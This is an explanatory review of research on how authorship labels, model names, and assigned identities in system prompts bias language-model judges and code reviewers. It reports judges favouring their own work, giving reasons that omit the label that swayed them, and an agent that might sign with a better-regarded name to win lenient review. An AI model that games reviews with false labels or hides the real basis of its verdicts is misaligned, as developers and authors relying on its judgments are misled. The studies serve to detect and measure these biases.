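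### How far the results reach

The author did this work in about 16.5 hours for an application to a research training programme, and nobody appears to have repeated it. The 63 pairs come from one generator, and a person checked only ten of them. The intervals don't measure how the results would change with other kinds of code. Polish and Chinese are too few languages to tell which feature of a prompt reverses the sign of the effect.

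All three reviewers judged 26 to 45 lines of code with reasoning switched off. That probably explains part of why Qwen was weak at telling clean code from buggy code, and it may also have increased the influence of names. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites work in which reasoning judges did better on coding tasks, but also work in which the effect of more reasoning differed between model families. So it's unclear whether, or by how much, reasoning would shrink the label effect. The experiment also included no closed models, which do much of the reviewing in practice.

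According to the author, the reviewers' training data can't cover any model released in 2025 or 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, yet its name raised Qwen's P(MERGE) by 0.189. If the author is right, Qwen must have been responding to the familiar words "Claude" and "Opus".

### Other tests of labelled code

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested how a model name affects a judge's accuracy on 5,352 pairs of solutions to programming tasks, each pair having one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions were new programs, repairs of faulty programs, or tests for a program. The prompt attributed the first solution to "the well-known model 'AlphaCode2'" (a coding system from Google DeepMind) and the second to "an anonymized system". The researchers ran every pair in both orders, so the name was on the correct solution half the time. The table shows the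 change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no label.

| Judge | Task | Name on the correct solution | Name on the wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | New programs | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Repairs | +5.1 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Tests | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | New programs | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Repairs | +3.3 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Tests | −15.0 | +1.4 |

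When judging new programs and repairs, Qwen2.5-Coder chose a solution five to seven percentage points more often if the name was attached to it, whether or not the solution was correct. Accuracy rose when the name was on the correct solution and fell by about the same amount when it was on the incorrect one, so average accuracy on new programs hardly changed (52.6% without the name and 52.4% with it).

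Qwen3-4B's results are harder to interpret. In one result, its accuracy fell 15 points when the name was on the correct test, but a general Qwen judge in the study answered in the required format only about 44% of the time. Both Qwen judges are also very small, and Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on new programs was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhao and colleagues didn't include a placebo name, so AlphaCode2's reputation may have had nothing to do with the shifts. A note attributing the first solution to the judge's own model family had no consistent effect.

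Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT judge, but these match Qwen3-4B's too closely to count as independent evidence. The tests covered 11 notes on three tasks, with the correct solution in first place. In all 33 cases, both judges' overall accuracy changed by the same amount to two decimal places. With the AlphaCode2 note, for example, both changed by +2.53, +3.34 and −14.95 points. Two different models wouldn't produce 33 matching figures by chance, so the GPT results need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

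Field data can show how common labelled reviews are, but not how the labels affect them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 45,269 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that one AI product had written and another had reviewed. CodeRabbit, a reviewing tool, suggested restructuring the code in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests and 10.5% of those on Copilot's. The tool may have reacted to the author's name, but the two products may also write different code for different projects. Three of the four products that reviewed both their own and others' code left 58% to 65% more comments on their own, mostly because a few pull requests had very many. This doesn't look like favouritism, but a product's own pull requests may also differ from the others it reviews. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb call for experiments that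 hide the source and keep the code's function the same.

### When a name is evidence about quality

A reviewer may be right to trust some model names more than others. If one model's code has more bugs than another's, ignoring the name would discard information that the reviewer may not get from reading the code.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model X puts a bug in 5% of its submissions and model Y in 10%. The reviewer misses 40% of bugs and never objects to clean code. If it finds nothing wrong, the chance that a bug remains is

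X: (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2.1%

Y: (0.10 × 0.4) / (0.10 × 0.4 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

At a threshold of 2.5%, the reviewer should merge X's code and test Y's, even if the two submissions are identical. This label effect is correct, but it depends on the code being hard but not impossible to check. A reviewer that missed only 5% of bugs should merge both submissions, since the remaining risks would be 0.3% and 0.6%, while one that missed every bug should test both.

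The labels also have to be true. Merging X's code without a test loses about 2.5 minutes on average, half a minute less than a test takes. Merging Y's code under X's name loses about 5.1 minutes, 2.1 more than a test takes. Trusting the name "X" therefore stops saving time once about a fifth of the code labeled "X" comes from Y. Because a bug takes up 40 times as much time as a test, a name has to be very reliable to justify skipping the test.

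Labels on real code can be wrong. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified authors partly by signatures in the text of pull requests, and they warn that people and tools can copy, change or remove these. An agent that wants a lenient review could also sign with a better-regarded name. A reviewer can't easily catch a false label by reading the code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models whether they had written a given solution, and balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. When the models had to pick which of two solutions a named model had written, they were consistently wrong on some pairs of models. Classifiers trained for the purpose do better, and *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) uses them to trace C code to the model that wrote it. A developer could verify labels with such a classifier, but it is simpler to record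 the source in the system that runs the agents.

Even when the labels are true, the reviewer needs a current track record for each model. A model's impression of its competitors comes from training text that may be a year or more out of date, and it may reflect what people wrote about a brand more than how often its code failed. Even a strict record of bugs can mislead if developers test code from trusted models less, because they'll find fewer of its bugs and the low count will seem to justify their trust.

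The LessWrong results fit the defence poorly. The bug rate of an unknown model doesn't depend on whether the instructions are in English or Polish, but Qwen's reaction did. Three reviewers with good information about the same models should also rank them in roughly the same order. The placebo effect alone isn't proof of a mistake, because an "AI" tag gives some information about where the code came from and could reasonably change a reviewer's estimate compared with no tag.

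A reviewer that uses names as evidence should rely on them more when code is harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues' results only partly support this. For repairs, the AlphaCode2 name changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about one point on easy pairs and by four to six points on hard ones. When Qwen2.5-Coder judged new programs, the effect was slightly larger on the easy pairs.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues found that judges are also swayed by statements that provide no evidence. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), they added the comment "correct code" to otherwise unchanged programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then caught 65.3% of the incorrect Python programs, compared with 80.7% without the comment. That judge is two years old, but a comment like this is easy to add, and so is a false model name.

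Neither of the two labelling experiments can show whether names improve decisions in practice, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all of the code in one, and the other attached a single name regardless of who had written the solution. A direct test would take code with known bugs from several current models and have each reviewer judge it with true labels and without labels. If the labelled reviews led to a lower total cost of testing and merged bugs, the reviewers would be using the names well.

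## Labels that say "yours" or "another model's", and telling the judge who it is

The labels "your own" and "another language model" name no company, so if they change a verdict, the cause must be either the distinction between the judge and everyone else or the judge's associations with language models in general. Researchers debated that distinction before anyone tested it with labels, because judges seemed to prefer their own work even when the prompt didn't identify it.

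### Why a judge might prefer its own text

Chae and colleagues summarise two explanations from 2024 for why judges favour their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model recognises its own text, the more it prefers that text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, attributed the preference to familiarity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a judge's own text usually has low perplexity for that judge. If judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text, they will favour their own writing even when they don't recognise it.

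The two explanations predict different effects from labels. If recognition matters, a label saying "this is yours" should raise the score whoever wrote the text, because it tells the judge what it would otherwise have to recognize. If familiarity matters instead, the score should stay the same, because the label doesn't change the text.

The evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognize it is a correlation, and other causes could produce it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, suggest that a model may rate a certain style highly and therefore write in it. It would then prefer its own text only because of that style.

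Later work questions how much of this self-preference is bias. A judge's own answers may really be better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the judge's scores for them with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' actual quality. Chae and colleagues report that *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found more self-preference in stronger models, but that much of it reflected better answers. Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of the self-preference they measured to judges that could not assess the answers reliably.

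It is also unclear whether models can recognise their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that they couldn't do so reliably. Most guesses about a text's author named GPT or Claude, and the models' written reasoning often linked high-quality text with those two families. Barkhordar and Thapa's results for code were also close to chance. The title of *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) claims the opposite for the newest models. If that is right, the recognition account becomes more plausible, and a false "your own" label may no longer affect judges that can tell it is false.

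### Story selections without a style

Chae and colleagues tried to remove the effect of style by having models select ready-made story elements. Their ten models included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, along with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model made 30 selections from a pool of 200 sentences, each time choosing the 20 it considered most useful for a single story. Two selections by GPT-5.5 shared about 11 or 12 sentences on average, while two random selections would share about 2. The selections also differed between models. A simple classifier, which guesses the source of a selection from the five most similar ones, was right 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

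Every judge then scored all 300 selections three times without labels, giving marks from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence (whether the sentences fit into one story), dimensionality (whether they depend on one another) and tellability (whether the story has a point). Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average than the others'. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi and 0.86 for GPT-5.5. At the opposite extreme, Qwen3.6-35B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than the others'.

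Kimi's gap looks like strong self-preference until one sees that nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model:

score = β₀ + β_S · is_self + (1 | judge) + (1 | selector) + (1 | selection)

The variable is_self is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise. Each term in brackets is a random intercept, an adjustment that the regression estimates separately for every judge, selector and selection. β_S is the number of extra points that judges give their own selections beyond what those adjustments predict.

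β_S was +0.18 with all ten judges, but 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which put at least 81% of their marks on two neighbouring scores. A judge that gives almost everything the same high mark also gives it to its own selections. If other judges give those selections lower marks, the difference shows up as self-preference.

The self effect averages zero across judges, but when Chae and colleagues let it differ between judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 points. So one judge may still favour its own selections by 0.4 points while another marks its own down by as much.

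The blind result is weaker evidence against the familiarity account than it seems. Chae and colleagues count it as evidence because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But perplexity depends largely on wording, and every selection drew on the same 200 sentences, shown in random order. The design removed most of the differences in wording that Wataoka and colleagues' explanation relies on, so it can't show whether familiarity matters in ordinary text.

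### The same selection under two labels

For the labelled round, each judge got 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one by another model, which it had scored as nearly equal in the blind round. It scored every selection three times under each label, always one selection at a time, which made 4,800 evaluations in all. These are the average scores:

| Real source | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
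|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

In the regression given earlier, the label effect β_L was +0.43 (p < 0.001). The effect of the real source, β_A, was +0.02, and the interaction, β_LA, was −0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. Adding these to the baseline of 4.48 gives the score for a judge's own selection under its true label, 4.48 + 0.43 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 4.92, as in the table. Because the interaction is close to zero, false labels moved the scores about as much as true ones did, with no sign that the judges detected the false ones.

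The effect of 0.43 points is larger than the 0.25-point margin within which Chae and colleagues had counted two selections as equally good. It was strongest for dimensionality (+0.57) and originality (+0.53), and weaker for tellability (+0.32) and coherence (+0.29). The effect rose to +0.47 without the two judges that barely distinguished between selections, so those judges don't explain it.

All ten judges gave higher scores under "your own" than under "another language model". They differed in how each label compared with the blind scores:

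| Judge | Change under "your own" | Change under "another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.131 | −0.523 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.175 | −0.444 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.147 | −0.386 | 0.533 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.081 | −0.265 | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.443 | +0.101 | 0.342 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.126 | −0.195 | 0.321 |
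| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 | −0.340 | 0.321 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 | 0.298 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 | 0.192 |

Six judges raised scores under one label and lowered them under the other. Claude and DeepSeek reliably changed their scores only under "your own", and GPT-5.5 only under "another language model". Llama lowered its scores under both. Averaged over the ten judges, "your own" added 0.15 points and "another language model" subtracted 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap between the labels is a penalty on work labelled as another model's.

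That split is less certain than the gap. The blind scores in the comparison also decided which selections got into the pairs, so a selection that scored high partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time, whatever the label. The labelled prompt also said the selector had made its choice as "most useful for writing a single fictional narrative", which the blind prompt left out. Both problems affect the two labels about equally, so they largely cancel in the gap between the labels but not in each label's change from the blind score.

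The two phrases also differ in more than whether the text is the judge's own, because only one of them mentions a language model. Popov's judges gave texts lower marks under model names than under human names, and a judge that marks down machine-made work in general might react to "another language model" for that reason alone. Chae and colleagues didn't include a third label that names neither the judge nor a language model, such as "an anonymous source", which would help separate the two effects.

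### The research-proposal test

Story elements are an unusual thing to judge, so Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals. Each of the ten models wrote three proposals on each of three topics, for a total of 90. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges scored them blind from 1 to 10, and the researchers then formed 85 pairs whose overall scores differed by at most 0.5. Each proposal got the same two labels as before.

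| Criterion | Effect of "your own" compared with "another language model" | p |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 | < 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | < 0.001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 | 0.202 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | 0.016 |

The real source again made no detectable difference. The label effect on the overall score was about 2% of the distance between the lowest and highest mark, compared with about 7% for the story selections. Judges may rely less on labels when they have a full proposal to read, but the drop could also come from changes in the scale, the criteria or the matching rule.

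Judges rated the same proposal as more novel but less feasible when the label said it was theirs. Chae and colleagues conclude that the label doesn't simply make judges more generous. One possible reason is that a proposal that looks more novel also looks harder to carry out. The drop in feasibility is small, though, and it is one of five tests. A standard correction for five tests requires p below 0.01, which the novelty result meets and the feasibility result does not.

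All of this work was in English. In practice, a judge is also more likely to get such information indirectly, for example when the software places an earlier answer in the conversation as the model's own turn. Self-refinement, where a model criticises and revises its own drafts, attributes the work to the judge by design, and Chae and colleagues warn that this may distort the evaluation.

### Sorting words under an assigned identity

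Lehr and colleagues changed what the prompt said about the judge but kept the items being judged the same. Most of their 72 experiments use a word-pairing task. The model gets eight good words (such as love, peace and smart) and eight bad ones (such as hate, war and dumb), and has to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. The score is the percentage of words for which the model pairs a good word with its own name or a bad word with the rival's, so 50% means no preference.

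In the companies' own apps, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted between 87% and 98% of the words in favour of their own names. These figures leave out some replies, mostly Claude's, in which the model put its own name after every word to avoid attaching bad words to a competitor. With those replies included, the lowest figure is 86%.

When the researchers repeated the GPT-4o test through the API, the interface that programs use to call a model, the preference disappeared. GPT-4o sorted 53% of the words in its own favour against Gemini and 51% against Claude. The apps put a hidden system prompt before the conversation. Lehr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat its prompt and found that it began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." The API doesn't include this sentence unless the developer adds it.

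When they added it, the preference returned. When they replaced it with a sentence telling GPT-4o it was Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o sorted nearly every word in favour of that rival. The table gives the share of words sorted in favour of the model's real name, with all scores from the API.

| Model tested | Other name | No identity given | Prompt gives the real identity | Prompt gives the other identity |
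|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 52.7% | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 51.3% | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | Kingo (invented) | – | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | – | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | – | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Kingo (invented) | – | 91.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen | – | 64.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Llama | – | 99.1% | 31.8% |
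| DeepSeek v3.2 | Mistral | – | 95.8% | 60.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | – | 91.3% | 39.3% |

A false identity lowered every model's score, usually to below 50%. The exceptions are Gemini against GPT and DeepSeek against Mistral. Only GPT-4o has a baseline without an identity, so we can't tell how far each prompt moved the other models.

Without an identity, GPT-4o averaged about 50% in the baseline, but its individual replies were not neutral. Against Claude, it favoured its own name in 120 replies and Claude's in 118, with 2 ties. In a typical reply, it sorted about 15 of the 16 words in favour of the same name. The system prompt mostly determined which name it favoured, which is easier to change than the strength of an opinion. This makes the enormous effect sizes in the article less surprising, since a task that produces all-or-nothing answers needs only a small push to go entirely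 one way.

### Priming, role-play and neutrality

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models associate "me" with "good", and that the system prompt determines which name counts as "me". The researchers also tested several other explanations.

A well-known rival's reputation is not the main reason the preference followed the false identity. The preference also followed the name Kingo, an invented model with no reputation, said to be made by a company called Ramp AI.

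Another possible explanation is priming, where the mere presence of a name in the prompt makes the model favour it. If priming were the cause, "You are not ChatGPT" should help GPT about as much as "You are ChatGPT" does. The researchers tried three wordings on two models. The next table again shows the share of words sorted in favour of the model's real name, always with GPT and Gemini as the two options.

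| How the prompt continues | GPT-4o, "not ChatGPT" | GPT-4o, "not Gemini" | Gemini 2.0 Flash, "not Gemini" | Gemini 2.0 Flash, "not ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is "a different prominent large language model" | 41.8% | 77.1% | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| "or any other model trained by" the same company | 50.4% | 37.8% | 87.0% | 71.1% |
| It is "a major LLM from a different family" | 44.4% | 81.6% | 77.1% | 87.0% |

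Affirming a model's real name had produced scores above 90%, but denying it never did. In the first and third rows, models preferred their own name less after it was denied than after the rival's name was denied, though for Gemini in the first row the difference could be due to chance. In the second row, they preferred their own name more after it was denied, as priming predicts. The main article says that the denial "often elicited stronger preferences for the other model", but Gemini kept preferring its own name in all six of its conditions, and GPT-4o's scores after "not ChatGPT" stayed within about 11 points of its baseline. The supplement more cautiously allows that priming may contribute. The two wordings that best fit the identity account also tell the model that it is some other language model, so they don't only deny an identity.

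A model told that it is ChatGPT might also be playing a role, writing what a loyal ChatGPT would write. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that such a model should stop favouring itself when told to be neutral. With "neutral and unbiased" added to the instructions, GPT-4o's score under its real identity fell from 94% to 84%, and its score under its false identity stayed near zero. Gemini's scores hardly changed. GPT-4o also refused the task 65 times out of 480, which it had not done before.

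This is a weak test of role-play. The task requires the model to choose a name for every word and not to answer at random, so the model has no obvious neutral answer short of refusing. It could follow the identity and word-sorting instructions but have no way to follow the neutrality instruction.

Lehr and colleagues' best evidence against role-play comes from a version that used pronouns instead of names and had no system prompt, so the models were given no role to play. GPT-4o paired "I", "me" and "myself" with good words and "they", "other" and "not me" with bad ones 99.9% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 78% of the time. However, people tend to write more warmly about "me" than about "other", and a model that learned from their writing might sort these words the same way without referring to itself. Lehr and colleagues also suggest that the pattern may come from such associations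 in the training text.

### Companies, executives and products

The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o sorted 98% of the words in favour of OpenAI over Google when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and 10% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share in favour of Google over OpenAI fell from 85% to 44%.

With chief executives, reputation mattered more than the assigned identity. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman for about 95% of the words under either identity. GPT-4o also preferred Pichai, assigning Altman only 38% of the words even when the prompt said that it was ChatGPT. The false identity lowered Altman's share to 9%, so identity still had an effect.

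Sorting words is very different from judging work, so Lehr and colleagues also asked for advice on three invented business decisions. In one, a job candidate thinks one company's model will "revolutionize life on Earth as we know it" and a competitor's is "mediocre and overrated". In another, a software firm considers a security product built on one model because its maker says it is better than the rival. In the third, a hospital considers a medical chatbot with a similar sales pitch. The researchers swapped the two model names, told the judge either its real identity or the rival's, and asked for ratings on 7-point scales, with 240 replies per condition.

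The next table gives the rating of the version that favours the judge's real family minus the rating of the version that favours the rival. A positive number means the version favouring the judge's real family got the higher rating.

| Decision | Judge | Rival | Prompt gives the real identity | Prompt gives the rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | GPT-4o | Gemini | +0.18 | −0.07 |
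| Job candidate | GPT-4o | Claude | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Job candidate | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Job candidate | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | +0.10 | −0.26 |
| Security software | GPT-4o | Gemini | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| Security software | GPT-4o | Claude | +0.16 | −0.15 |
| Security software | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Security software | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | −0.01 | −0.38 |
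| Medical chatbot | GPT-4o | Gemini | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Medical chatbot | GPT-4o | Claude | +0.25 | −0.16 |
| Medical chatbot | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | −0.06 | −0.33 |
| Medical chatbot | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | −0.14 | −0.38 |

In every row, the false identity moved the ratings towards the rival, and the shift was statistically significant in all but one (Gemini and GPT on security software). One underlying score, Gemini's rating of a candidate, is 4.806 in the main article and 4.606 in the supplement. Only 4.606 fits the effect size printed beside it.

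On average, the version that matched the assigned identity scored 0.16 points higher. Lehr and colleagues prefer standardised effect sizes, which look much larger because a model's ratings vary so little from reply to reply. They also calculate that a randomly drawn rating of the matching version would be higher than one of the other version 65.6% of the time. These ratings come from separate replies, because the judge never saw both versions together. A difference of 0.16 points would matter mainly when products are nearly equal.

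The advantage averaged 0.08 points under the real identity and 0.24 under the false one. We can't tell why, because no condition left the identity out. Both judges may already have favoured the rivals, and the real identity may have only partly offset this. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the Claude-based chatbot as safer even when the prompt identified the judge as Gemini.

Asking for neutrality helped little here too. In six repeats with the "neutral and unbiased" instruction, the 66.1% figure for those tests fell to 64.9%. Only GPT-4o's preference among job candidates shrank noticeably.

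Every scenario claims that one model beats another, so the ratings mix self-preference with reactions to praise and insult. They also concern people and products connected to a model, not work that the judge might have written. Lehr and colleagues speculate that the same association could one day bias AI systems towards their own continued operation, but these experiments don't test that.

### Whether a judge knows its own name

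Without the invisible sentence that the apps include, many models can't reliably say which model they are. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o, "Please tell me which version of Claude you are." In ChatGPT, it always corrected the question. Through the API, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0 and only once denied being Claude. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually said that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it. Both models usually denied being the other, so the confusion was mostly about Claude.

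*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) had already sorted such mistakes into types, including models that give another model's name and models that name the wrong developer. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that claimed to come from another organisation mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *STEMMA*'s prompts were designed to provoke these errors, so the results don't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

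Newer models are better at identifying themselves, at least by family. Lehr and colleagues asked four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) the same kind of question through the API. The models named the right family in 314 of 320 replies, though none gave its exact model name. *Know Thyself?* likewise found that models generally know their family. Lehr and colleagues chose older models without reasoning for the identity experiments because they were easier to confuse. The effect of a false identity on a current reasoning judge is therefore an open question.

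A judge's uncertain knowledge of its name explains how "your own" and the judge's brand name can give different results. "Your own" tells the judge directly that the work is its own. The label "Gemini" does so only if the judge connects that name with itself, and it always brings in the reputation of the brand. As a rough formula:

effect of the judge's own brand name = r + k × s

In the formula r + ks, r is the effect of the brand's reputation, s is the effect of the judge taking the work for its own, and k is how far the judge connects the name with itself, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is −0.20 and s is +0.15. A judge that doesn't know its own name would mark the work down by 0.20, and one that does would mark it down by 0.05. If r were +0.10, the same two judges would raise the mark by 0.10 and 0.25. An experimenter who sees only the final change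 can't tell a bad reputation from a judge that doesn't know its own name.

This fits the results so far. All ten of Chae and colleagues' judges scored work higher when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled as another model's, whereas real family names raised some judges' scores for their own work and lowered others', both for essays and for code. A brand's reputation can be good or bad, so r can raise or lower the score of work that carries its label. The formula is only a sketch, since a judge that connects a brand with itself might also react differently to praise for that brand.

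An experimenter could separate self-preference from reputation by combining the two designs. The judge would mark the same text under the label "Gemini" with three system prompts: one that gives it no identity, one that says it is Gemini, and one that says it is Claude. Each prompt would also need a run without the label, because an assigned identity might change how strict the judge is in general. If the label's effect grows when the prompt says that the judge is Gemini, the increase comes from self-preference, not reputation. Neither Chae and colleagues nor Lehr and colleagues ran this combination. Until someone does, a developer who tests a judge through an API shouldn't assume that it will react to its own brand the same way in an app whose system prompt tells it which model it is.

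## Claims that the author is human, expert, AI or of a given nationality

The labels in the experiments so far named a model, a company or the judge itself, but many everyday labels only put the author into a category. A website may mark an answer as "AI-generated" or as written by a doctor, and a submission form may show an author's country and university. These labels give the judge no brand reputation to use, but its training text contains many opinions about doctors, machines and countries. Popov's judges gave slightly higher marks to texts under human names than to the same texts under model names.

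### Human, expert, language model or unknown

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether four claimed origins of a text change the judgments of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit posts that explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for judges of creative writing. They had to pick the better text in each pair and give a short reason. Two sentences in the prompt stated the origin of the texts, which could be "a human author", "a human expert in the field", a large language model or "an unknown source".

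The judge saw each pair twice, with the texts in the same positions but the labels swapped the second time. The researchers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but they calculate the change in how often the judge chooses a given text. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labeled human and the second was labeled "unknown", and 64% of the time after the swap, so they report a verdict shift rate of 14 points.

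That difference can hide flips. Suppose the judge picks whichever text has the human label in a share f of the pairs, picks whichever text does not have it in a share a, and ignores the labels in the rest. Then

share of verdicts that flip = f + a

reported verdict shift rate = f − a

With f = 10% and a = 3% (invented numbers), 13% of the verdicts flip, but the reported rate is 7%. The reported figure therefore shows the direction of a label's effect, and gives only a lower limit on the number of changed verdicts. These are the results, in percentage points:

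| Judge | Texts | Human over unknown | Human over language model | Language model over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Explanations | +7 | +4 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Explanations | +3 | +6 | +5 |
| GPT-4o | Stories | +14 | +16 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stories | +6 | +22 | +5 |

All twelve figures are positive, so the order is human, language model, unknown for both judges and both kinds of text. The small figures are weak evidence individually. If the labels had no effect and four verdicts flipped by chance, all four would flip in the same direction 12.5% of the time, and five would do so 6% of the time. So even in the best case for the researchers, none of the four results for language model over unknown is significant on its own.

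The expert label was compared only with "unknown", for GPT-4o on the explanations. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and 44% when the labels were swapped, a shift of 18 points, compared with 7 for the plain human label. The expert and plain human labels were never compared directly, so the reported ranking, with the expert at the top, combines these two separate comparisons. On the same answers, a claim about the year of writing had a larger effect than any claim about the author. GPT-4o favoured a text labelled "2025" over one labelled "1950" by 30 points.

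The tables don't include a blind condition, so it's unclear whether a human label helped a text or the other label hurt it. Averaged over both arrangements of the labels, Gemini chose the first story 82% of the time when the labels were "human" and "unknown", 72% when they were "human" and "language model", and about 56% when they were "language model" and "unknown". If the stories and their order were the same throughout, as the design implies, the choice of labels alone changed this rate by up to 26 points. A blind condition would have helped to explain the change. The verdict shift rate doesn't capture this effect, because it compares two runs with the same two labels.

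### When the reasons leave out the label

*The Silent Judge* also measures the cue acknowledgement rate, the share of the judge's written reasons that mention the label. The rate was zero in every condition. Both judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, even for choices that changed with the labels.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Five of GPT-4o's six figures for the source labels are identical in both papers, so the second paper probably reuses these results and doesn't confirm them independently. The next table shows the results for the stories, with shifts in percentage points and mentions as a share of all the reasons.

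| Judge | Human over language model: shift | Mentions | Educated over uneducated: shift | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

On the explanations, the human label gained only 6 or 7 points with GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. The researchers suggest that judges rely more on labels when the criteria are open-ended, as with stories. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted by 7 points on the stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 22 in the earlier paper, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

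An honest judge need not mention a label that made no difference to its verdict. But if a verdict flips when the labels are swapped, the labels helped to decide it in both runs. A judge that mentioned the label every time this happened would have an acknowledgement rate at least as high as its verdict shift rate. For Qwen and the education label, the verdict shift rate was 74% and the acknowledgement rate was 13%. For GPT-4o's preference for human authors, the rates were 16% and zero.

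The wording of the prompt may explain part of the gap. The explanations prompt told the judge to consider "correctness and clarity" and to explain briefly why the chosen response was better. A judge that follows these instructions will talk about the text, because a person's education doesn't make a sentence clearer. The template also had the judge give its choice before its reason. A judge's failure to mention the label is therefore poor evidence that it was hiding anything. When asked, the code reviewers in the LessWrong experiment could nearly always name the submitter, which suggests that judges can often report a label. Neither paper tested whether they could also report the label's influence.

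When a judge's explanation doesn't mention the author label, the reason for the omission makes little difference to someone who relies on the explanation. An author whose low mark was blamed on unclear writing will appeal on those grounds, although clearer writing may not have changed the mark. A developer who searches a thousand explanations for mentions of the author and finds none has learned almost nothing about whether labels affect the judge. Swapping the labels and running the judge again reveals these effects, whatever the judge writes.

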